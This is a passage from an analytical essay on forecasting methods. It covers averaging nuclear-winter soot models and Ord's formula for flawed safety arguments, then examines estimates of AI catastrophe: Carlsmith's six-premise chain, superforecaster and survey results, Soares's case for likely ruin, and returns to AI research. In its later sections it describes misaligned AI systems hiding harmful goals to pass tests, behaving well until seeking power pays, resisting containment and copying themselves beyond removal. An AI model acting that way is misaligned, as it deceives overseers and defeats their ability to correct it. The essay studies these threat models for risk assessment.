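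Pinsent agreed that firestorms were the crux. He had considered a yes-or-no model but couldn't find a fair way to turn the evidence into a weight, because he had only two bombed cities and simulations from teams that might have political agendas. He called his own approach "highly subjective" and thought it roughly amounted to saying that firestorms are possible but fairly rare.

This reply concedes a good deal, because Pinsent had already given the Rutgers result a low weight by placing 5 Tg at the 95th percentile. Using a smooth curve still requires choosing a weight, and it makes that choice harder for readers to see and dispute.

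Grilo raised a problem for Hinge's method too. In 2019 the Los Alamos team described its run with 72 grams of fuel per square centimetre as clearly a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 metres per second. That partly answers Robock's complaint that the model had never produced a firestorm. But only 6.4% of the soot reached the stratosphere in the 40 minutes simulated, almost the same as the 6.2% in the earlier run without a firestorm.

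The run put 1.53 Tg into the stratosphere. Dividing that by 10 to 100 to correct for overcounted soot, then multiplying by Grilo's factor of 3.4 for soot that rises later, gives 0.05 to 0.5 Tg. If Los Alamos is right, a firestorm could produce the intermediate amounts that the yes-or-no model leaves out.

Denkenberger replied that soot typically takes days to reach the stratosphere, so 40 minutes is too short to show whether it gets there. The run also left out latent heat, and Grilo's factor of 3.4 comes from fires that weren't firestorms. These are good reasons to doubt the low figure, but Grilo's point about the structure still holds. A forecaster needs one probability that firestorms form and another that, if they do, they lift most of their soot. Someone who puts these at 50% and 60% should give the Rutgers figure a weight of 30%.

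Epidemiologists face the same choice when they combine predictions of an outbreak. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares two standard methods. A linear opinion pool averages the probabilities that the models assign to each outcome, so the combined curve can have two peaks when two models disagree. A Vincent average, or quantile average, averages the models' values at each percentile, which usually gives one peak in the middle.

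In their example, one model predicts about 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10, and the other about 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Both methods give a mean of 110. The Vincent average has a standard deviation of 7.5, while the linear opinion pool's works out to about 12.7 because it also includes the difference between the two models' means.

The Vincent average suits models that are noisy measurements of the same thing, because the noise partly cancels. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites evidence that it performs better when individual forecasts have large biases. Weather forecasters also have good reason to use it, because in *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times*, a weighted mixture of well-calibrated models produced forecasts that were too wide.

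But weather forecasters can check their method against the actual weather, which nobody can do for burning cities. When a method can't be checked, Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing one based on why the models probably differ. The soot models differ over what happens inside a burning city, and averaging won't cancel that out. Weighted scenarios therefore seem better, with a curve inside each scenario to allow for some cities burning and others not.

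### Three averages of two numbers

Suppose the Rutgers model predicts 5 Tg and the Los Alamos model 0.05 Tg, the bottom of the range worked out above. There are at least three ways to reduce them to one number:

| Weight on 5 Tg | Weight on 0.05 Tg | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 4.5 Tg | 3.2 Tg | 5 Tg |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 Tg | 0.5 Tg | Anything from 0.05 to 5 Tg |
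| 10% | 90% | 0.55 Tg | 0.08 Tg | 0.05 Tg |

The higher prediction largely determines the arithmetic mean. Even with a weight of 10%, the 5 Tg prediction accounts for more than 90% of the mean. With equal weights, lowering the Los Alamos prediction a hundredfold, to 0.0005 Tg, reduces the arithmetic mean by 1% but the geometric mean by a factor of ten. If the Los Alamos model predicted no soot, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other model predicted.

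In the bottom row the median is 0.05 Tg, and it would still be 0.05 Tg if the other model predicted 500 Tg. Howerton and colleagues describe the median as an extreme form of trimming that ignores every value except the central one. Ignoring an outlier is useful when it is probably a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, but here the outlier is the dangerous case.

Grilo has used the median to combine extinction estimates from different statistical curves fitted to the same data. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who has written about combining forecasts, told him that the mean was more appropriate. Sevilla thought the wide spread of the estimates meant that most of the uncertainty came from a possible fat tail, in which extreme events are much more likely, and that the priority was to rule that out.

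The arithmetic mean is the right average for estimating expected harm. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, the expected number of deaths is at least 100 million, even if the other 90% is harmless. The geometric mean is reasonable for combining several rough measurements of one quantity, such as surveys of the fuel in a single city, if their errors tend to be proportional to the true value.

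The forecaster should also average the harm rather than the amount of soot. Suppose a large war has an equal chance of putting 150 Tg or 1 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. Even on Xia's most optimistic assumptions, 150 Tg would leave about 2.9 billion people without food, and a 50% chance of that gives an expected number of about 1.45 billion. Averaging the soot instead gives about 75 Tg, which is below Grilo's threshold of 84 Tg for a worldwide food shortage and would suggest that everyone could eat.

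### Combining people's forecasts

Research on forecasting often favours the geometric mean, but most of it is about combining people's opinions. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that argues against using the geometric mean, uses the example of two experts, one who gives an event a 1% chance and one who gives it 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. The usual alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 3.2%.

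There is decent evidence for this alternative. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested it on 1,300 people's answers to 69 questions about geopolitics, and it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also beat them in a later test on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, although giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy about twice as much as changing the averaging method. The Metaculus test included only probabilities between 1% and 99%, so it is weak evidence about how to combine estimates of one in a million.

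Sevilla defends the geometric mean of odds with an example in which an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%. Sevilla argues that the combined estimate should change if the insider's estimate were 0.01% instead. The arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 1% to 0.3%.

Toby Ord objected to the geometric method with a different case, in which two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50%, and the other at 0.00000000001%. The method gives a combined risk of about one in three million, but it would still be unwise to sleep there.

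The two examples are compatible. In the first, each person's estimate adds something to the other's, while in the second, one surveyor has probably made a serious mistake and we don't know which. Sevilla accepts the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and recommends the geometric mean of the odds for people who have each already weighed all the arguments. The soot models are closer to having mutually exclusive assumptions, and the 2022 tournament's forecasters are closer to having each weighed all the arguments. The choice of mean can change a headline result severalfold. In Froolow's model of AI catastrophe, the answer is 1.6% or 9.65% depending on that choice.

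### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these averages assume that one of the models is about right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, look at what follows if an argument for a very low risk contains a mistake. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering P(X | A) can't bring the overall risk below that one in a million.

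Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the background theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. One of their examples of a failed model comes from the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because one ingredient, lithium-7, underwent reactions they had left out. Varying the inputs would not have revealed the missing reactions.

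Another example is a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The study used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers noticed a flaw. The study had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed any other outcome.

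Uncertainty can also lower an estimate, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. Ord and colleagues apply the argument to their own method too. Even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate in the first example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

This formula clearly applies to Grilo's extinction estimate of about 6 in a trillion per year, which also depends on his choice of average. He combined two figures, one from his nuclear model and one from the history of war deaths. Their arithmetic mean, with equal weights, is 47 times higher than his result. To get his result from an arithmetic mean, he would have to give his nuclear model only about a 1% chance of being right.

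The formula adds the chance that both of his calculations are wrong. P(X | not A) is roughly what someone would believe about the risk without having seen his argument. Two candidates are Oman's lower figure, combined with a 10% chance of a large war per century, and the superforecasters' estimate:

| Belief if Grilo's argument is flawed | Annual risk | Contribution with a 1% chance of a flaw | Contribution with a 10% chance of a flaw |
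|---|---|---|---|
| Oman's lower figure | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Superforecasters, to 2050 | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 28 million | 1 in 2.8 million |

Even the smallest contribution is about 17 times Grilo's whole estimate. He replied to such criticism that his one-in-a-million chance of extinction after a food shortage already allows for unknown factors. He also calculated that, if the superforecasters were right, his model must be missing 99.9998% of the risk, which he would find very surprising. His critic thought a gap like this was normal for tiny estimates. For example, the calculated chance that a program meant to print random digits will print 200 zeros in a row is extremely small, and almost all of the real chance comes from a possible bug.

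The size of the correction is still uncertain, though. The contributions in the table differ by a factor of about 3,600, entirely because of two guesses, the fallback and the chance of error. Someone who wanted a high estimate could set both high, for this or any other risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad has similarly criticized arguments that assign a 1% chance to far-fetched claims about the distant future without evidence. He points out that anyone can invent more such claims, and that most must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. In the same debate, another writer imagined asking seven-year-olds how fast gravity weakens with distance. The right exponent is 2. If a fifth of the children say 20, another fifth say 200 and the rest say 2, the average is about 45. Cutting the weight of each wrong answer to 3.3% still leaves an average of about 9.

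A flaw in an argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. When the two researchers corrected the collider study, the upper limit on the risk fell to below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues partly answer the worry that their formula could make anything look dangerous, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Nuclear war has plausible routes to disaster, which justifies a larger second term than for a pencil. The formula is a good reason to reject a claim of near-certain safety, but the replacement figure needs its own supporting argument.

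### Models that share parts

A second model that supports the same conclusion reduces the chance that the conclusion rests entirely on mistakes, provided the two models' errors are independent. If each model has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If they share code that has a 5% chance of being wrong, but their other errors are independent and each model's overall chance of error is still 10%, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 5.3%.

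The soot studies share inputs as well as the climate model that Mills and the Los Alamos team both ran. Livermore's 2020 study is not independent evidence for the Rutgers soot figure, because Wagman and colleagues chose to release 5 Tg for every 100 fires to make their results comparable with the earlier studies. Grilo left the study out of his soot estimate for that reason, while Hinge had criticised Pinsent for leaving it out of his. Grilo is right about the amount of soot, but Hinge has a point because Livermore ran its own simulations of how high the soot rose.

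For models whose errors are equally uncertain and equally correlated, a standard formula gives the number of independent models they are worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Grilo considered 111 models in his analysis of past wars. If we assume, for illustration, that their errors had a correlation of 0.9, together they would provide only as much information as about 1.1 independent models. Curves fitted to the same historical record may well have correlated errors, because any gap or bias in the record affects all of them.

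Agreement between forecasts can also support an estimate different from the one they share. Ord gives the example of a jack, a queen and a king dealt to three players, A, B and C, where the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and say that C has a 50% chance of winning. This means neither of them has the king, so C is certain to win, although every ordinary average of the two forecasts is 50%.

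Counting papers is a poor way to set weights. The Rutgers group has published more on nuclear winter than Los Alamos or Livermore, so weighting every paper equally would give the group more influence just for publishing more. It would be better to weight the disputed assumptions directly, starting with what share of the fuel burns, how much soot it produces and how high the soot rises. Each study should count only towards the assumptions it tested.

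## Which assumptions drive estimates of AI catastrophe?

The six-premise argument in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the clearest AI counterpart to the nuclear chain. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would take power nobody meant them to have and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

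Here, an APS system counts as aligned if it won't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
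| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He thought the true figure might be a percentage point or two higher, because AI systems could take power without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed.

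None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions extinction, and people could permanently lose power and still survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate arguments. To turn Carlsmith's figure into an extinction risk, a forecaster would have to multiply it by a seventh factor, the chance that disempowerment ends in extinction.

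### Which premise matters most?

AI has advanced so far since 2021 that the first premise now looks close to certain. Raising its probability from 65% to 99% increases the overall estimate to 7.8%. The second premise also looks much more likely, because AI companies already sell systems that plan and act for their users. Setting both premises at 99% gives 9.7%, which is close to Carlsmith's revised estimate, although he may have had other reasons for the change.

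The other premises can move the total much further. In this table the first premise stays at 99%, and only one of the others changes from Carlsmith's value:

| Premise changed | Total if it is 5% | Total if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 0.6% | 10.8% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 1.0% | 17.6% |

Changing the estimate for alignment difficulty alone can move the overall probability from 1% to nearly 18%. Changing the estimate for disempowerment can have the same effect, because Carlsmith gave both premises 40%. As in the nuclear chain, the premise with the widest range of plausible values affects the result most.

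Changing one number at a time also assumes the rest stay the same. When Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at 40%, he allowed for the progress researchers might make in 50 years. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time, and the estimate for the third premise should probably rise along with the estimate for the first.

Ten of the report's twelve reviewers gave separate values for at least the first five premises. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published superforecasters' answers to the same questions.

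| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |

David Thorstad gave both the 0.1% and the 0.5%. Without his estimates, the reviewers' answers on alignment and on disempowerment each vary about fivefold. Their answers on trillion-dollar failures vary more, mainly because one anonymous reviewer gave 10%. The ninefold range on the first premise was one of the widest in 2021, but AI progress has since removed most of it.

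The superforecasters' first three answers multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous systems, but far more optimistic about what would happen next. Part of the gap comes from the last premise, which is largely a question of values. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future may not regard an AI takeover as a catastrophe, and evidence about how AI behaves might not change that person's mind. Without the last premise, the estimates for what happens after deployment still differ 21-fold.

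### Thousands of random combinations

Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. In 2022 a health economist who writes under the name Froolow explored the uncertainty more systematically, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that someone would invent the technology, dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately. A spreadsheet then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, it picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together.

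Just over half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulated worlds. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Low answers outweigh high ones in this method because no probability can exceed 100%. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% reduces this to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves it at 1.3%.

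Readers objected to the headline average. The arithmetic mean, which is the right one for expected harm, is about 9.7%, but randomly mixing different people's answers lowers that too. One reader imagined two people who each answer six questions. One says 10% every time, which multiplies to one in a million, and the other says 99% every time, which multiplies to 94%. The average of these two results is 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each question, the average falls to 2.6%. Most of the simulated worlds then combine answers from two people with quite different views of how AI works, and match neither view.

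Froolow tested how much mixing different respondents' answers mattered by keeping each respondent's answers together. The arithmetic mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. Mixing had therefore nearly halved the arithmetic mean, a large effect but smaller than that of choosing between the two means. Each simulated world is only a combination of survey answers, so finding that half of them fall below 3% is weak evidence about the actual risk, especially if many respondents share the same mistake.

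Another objection was that Froolow had taken Carlsmith's chain as given. A literature search found 11 usable models, but ten were reviews of Carlsmith's report that changed his numbers and kept his structure. Froolow tried merging six steps into four, which produced fewer extremely low results and left the 1.6% figure largely unchanged. That test still treats every step as necessary, so it can't show what would happen if there were several separate routes to catastrophe, or if a second dangerous system could succeed after people had contained the first.

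Comparing the low-risk and high-risk simulations was more useful because it showed which answers best distinguished them. For unintended catastrophes, the most informative question was whether people could contain a misaligned system that was trying to take over. The self-described experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the other respondents gave roughly even odds. This question accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. By that measure, research on containment has a high value of information, whichever average a forecaster prefers.

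### What if alignment comes first?

In a companion essay, Froolow turned Carlsmith's chain into a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. Each has its own uncertain timing, and whichever comes first prevents the others. The original chain has a deadline but no order of events within it, so it can't represent a world in which researchers solve alignment after dangerous systems exist but before any of them causes a catastrophe. Letting the events happen in any order reduced the estimate from 9.8% to 6.7%.

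The essay makes a good case that structural assumptions deserve more scrutiny, but it is less clear whether its lower figure is more accurate. Froolow's model treats alignment as a single breakthrough that permanently ends the danger, so it cannot represent a technique that works on one generation of systems and fails on the next. The model may also count the chance of solving alignment twice, since people who estimate how hard alignment will be may already have allowed for researchers solving it in time, as Carlsmith explicitly did.

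### Do long chains push estimates down?

Some critics think that estimating a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several stages gives answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put the overall chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's numbers.

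Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake is estimating the risk at each stage without imagining that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careful world there is a 10% chance that alignment fails, and if it does, a 10% chance that people can't correct the failure. In a careless world both figures are 70%. Averaged over the two worlds, each step has a 40% risk, and multiplying them gives 16%. But anyone who learns that alignment has failed should suspect that the world is careless, and should raise the risk that people can't correct the failure from 40% to 62.5%, which makes the correct product 25%.

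People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who assigns 60% to each of six steps that deserve 80% gets an overall probability of 5% instead of 26%, and listing more steps makes the error worse. Finally, forecasters may overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list extra steps.

He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the odds of reviving a person frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were all conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had looked for other routes and found no likely ones. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier steps having already happened, but argued that two examples don't make a fallacy and that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many potential customers will buy something. Unlike forecasters of AI takeover,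 though, businesses can check each step against sales data.

Carlsmith acknowledged the problem and rewrote his argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, although he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. In a comment on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

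A few forecasters estimated the total directly as well as step by step, which gives some evidence on who is right. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most worried of the ten reviewers, gave answers that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but part of the superforecasters' gap may come from multiplying medians, which need not give the median of their individual products. Froolow's respondents gave direct estimates that roughly matched their products. The effect is probably real for some people, but these cases suggest it changes estimates by a factor of five at most, far too little to explain why they range from below one in a million to above 77%.

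### Starting from doom

The estimate of more than 77% comes from Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares thinks Carlsmith's question is backwards. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which he wrote as So8res (2022), treats catastrophe as the default and lists what has to go right to prevent it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) At least one leading developer must have enough time to make its system safe before a competitor deploys a dangerous one. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Managers must tell real solutions from fake ones while under great pressure to move quickly. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

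Estimates that multiply the chances of everything survival requires can overstate the risk by wrongly treating those chances as independent. If survival requires ten things and each has an 80% chance of going right, the chance of survival is about 11% if they are independent. If all ten depend entirely on whether institutions are competent, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of survival is 80%. The same ten judgements can therefore support a risk of 89% or 20%, depending on how the modeller assumes they are related.

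Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, and says that listing more of them can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, which he thinks is small. His main evidence is the American government's early response to COVID-19, when it restricted private testing. He says he would abandon his view if people became much more competent about AGI than they seem to be about everything else. He states what would change his mind more clearly than most forecasters do, but his figure then depends mostly on a broad judgement about institutions.

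Readers noticed that his list omits an important assumption, that a misaligned AGI would succeed if it tried to defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is weak compared with what machines could achieve, and pointed to a program that surpassed centuries of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of practice. The example shows how far machines can outperform people at a well-defined task, but not that an AI system could quickly gain control of factories and armies. Carlsmith notes that some kinds of science and technology need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time however clever the planner is.

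Engineers typically combine the two structures in a fault tree, a method from the nuclear industry that works backwards from a failure to its causes. It joins causes with an AND gate if all of them are necessary and with an OR gate if any one is enough. Carlsmith's six premises form a single AND gate, while Soares's conditions for survival work like an OR gate because failing any one of them leads to disaster. A realistic tree would need both kinds of gate. If Carlsmith's route and a second, independent route each had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the combined risk would be 9.75%.

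*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes fault trees and similar tools. It notes that people dispute both the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios and the numbers to put in them, and that analysts usually handle this with narratives and alternative scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

### Mapping the disagreements

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) attempts to lay out how all these assumptions fit together. It expands an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah into a large map of hypotheses, with arrows showing which ones affect which others. For example, whether advanced AI acts as an agent affects whether it would try to improve itself. That affects how suddenly its abilities might grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe.

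The map shows that disaster from misaligned AI could be avoided either by aligning a system before anyone deploys it or by correcting problems as they appear. It also distinguishes a sudden takeover by one system or coalition from a gradual loss of control. Because one hypothesis can affect many others, a map like this can represent the careful and careless worlds of the earlier example, which a list of six percentages can do only if the forecaster works out the connections mentally.

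The MTAIR team planned to add probabilities from experts, and the 2022 report includes a first software version that can take them. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. Meyer says this reduces weeks of effort to minutes, but the extraction is still imperfect. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* shows that the MTAIR team used Carlsmith's chain as the detailed "inside view" in its software demonstration, so treating that demonstration and Carlsmith's own model as independent models of AI risk would count the chain twice.

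Some newer quantitative models focus on narrower dangers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm from cyberattacks without AI, then estimates how much AI adds. It links the second estimate to AI systems' scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, and combines all of this in a Bayesian network. Sampling from the network can show how much each risk factor contributes to the extra harm and to the uncertainty.

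Cyberattacks suit this approach because they happen often, so modellers have data for a baseline and can revise the AI part of the model as test scores change. A takeover model has no such baseline. Test scores could still inform its premise about capability, but they would be much less useful for its premises about how people would respond.

### The cruxes that recur

Three questions recur in these models, however the problem is framed. The first is whether training gives AI systems harmful goals that developers fail to notice. Carlsmith was concerned that developers select systems for good measured behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their goals, so a system might behave well in tests only to get deployed. He considered this possible but fairly specific, since the system would have to care about what happens after the tests, expect to gain from deployment and escape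 detection. He also thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

Thorstad doubts an earlier step, instrumental convergence. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea don't establish a version strong enough to support the case for existential risk. If he is right, a system could have the wrong goals and still pose little danger to humanity. That helps to explain why his answers to Carlsmith's questions multiply to about 0.00002%. But finding that the existing arguments are too weak doesn't by itself justify a probability that low.

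The models also depend on assumptions about whether people will heed warnings. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller failures before any trillion-dollar one, which was one of his main reasons for thinking the fourth premise might be false. As precedents, he mentions that nuclear power declined in some countries after accidents and that scientists have refrained from cloning people. Soares expects few useful warnings, because a system would have to be capable enough to do serious damage but still be possible to stop. One of Carlsmith's reviewers wanted the response to warnings to be a separate step in the argument, which would have let forecasters disagree about it openly.

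Warnings are also less likely if harmful goals stay hidden. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after deployment, until seeking power became worth the risk of getting caught. A forecaster who becomes more worried about hidden goals should therefore usually expect fewer warnings and assign higher probabilities to both the third and fourth premises.

Disagreement is greatest over whether people could correct a serious failure. If a failure caused a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, the superforecasters put the chance of full disempowerment at 5%, Carlsmith at 40% and Kokotajlo at 95%. Governments could ban certain systems, and companies could recall them. But a system might have copied itself too widely to be removed, and a company that switched to a safer but weaker design might lose out to less cautious competitors.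 Carlsmith thought correction would be hardest if AI did more of the work of improving AI, because capabilities could then grow faster than people could learn from each failure.

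## Which assumptions drive forecasts of how fast AI will advance?

The speed of AI progress affects risk estimates mainly because it determines how long people have to notice and correct a failure. Suppose governments need two years to agree on a response to the first serious accident. At the usual pace, AI systems would by then be two years ahead of the one that failed. If progress were nine times faster, those two years would bring advances that usually take 18, and the response might no longer suit the new systems.

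Carlsmith's premise on timing covers only whether dangerous systems become possible by 2070. Forecasters who study speed try to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research without people, and how quickly it will improve after that. The date they forecast depends mostly on how they extrapolate past trends. The later pace depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which improves AI further.

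### Returns to research

If this loop keeps accelerating progress without additional chips, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion. The obstacle is that once researchers have made the easy improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data, each further gain takes more work.

The parameter r, or returns to research, measures the balance between the two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power.

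Suppose automated researchers do all the work on a fixed stock of chips, and the last doubling of cumulative research took them 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as much research. If r is 1.2, their efficiency rose by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, during the last doubling, so they now do 2.3 times as much research per month. The next doubling takes 12 × 2 ÷ 2.3 = 10.4 months. If r is 0.8, their efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.74, and the next doubling takes 13.8 months.

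Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the eleventh takes 3 months when r is 1.2 and 48 months when r is 0.8. When r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold per year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

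The paper compares this with earlier estimates. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, produced one with Daniel Eth and another with Tom Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, studied computer chess. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models and for computer vision.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
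|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.13 times as long |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.95 times |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.87 times |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.84 times |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.54 times |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several | None | 1–4 | 0.13 to 1 times |

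Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table, because Forethought's two papers draw heavily on the same 2024 research.

Davidson and Houlden then estimated how much progress the loop could produce. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines r with estimates of how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought gives a roughly 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year, a 40% chance of that much in four months (nine times the usual pace), and about a 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year.

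The simulations give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, but this follows almost directly from the range chosen for r. Davidson and Houlden spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, and 58% of that scale lies above 1. Lowering the top of the range to 2 would reduce that share to 43% without any new evidence about values near 1. Pinsent's soot curve depended similarly on its lower end.

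Tadepalli argues that a high r isn't enough unless AI also takes over a growing share of research tasks, because the remaining human work would otherwise hold back progress. Efficiency must also improve, because otherwise the fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of automated researchers. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%.

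Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. According to the sensitivity analysis, which is more useful, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by about a factor of ten.

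### Does a lack of computing power stop the loop?

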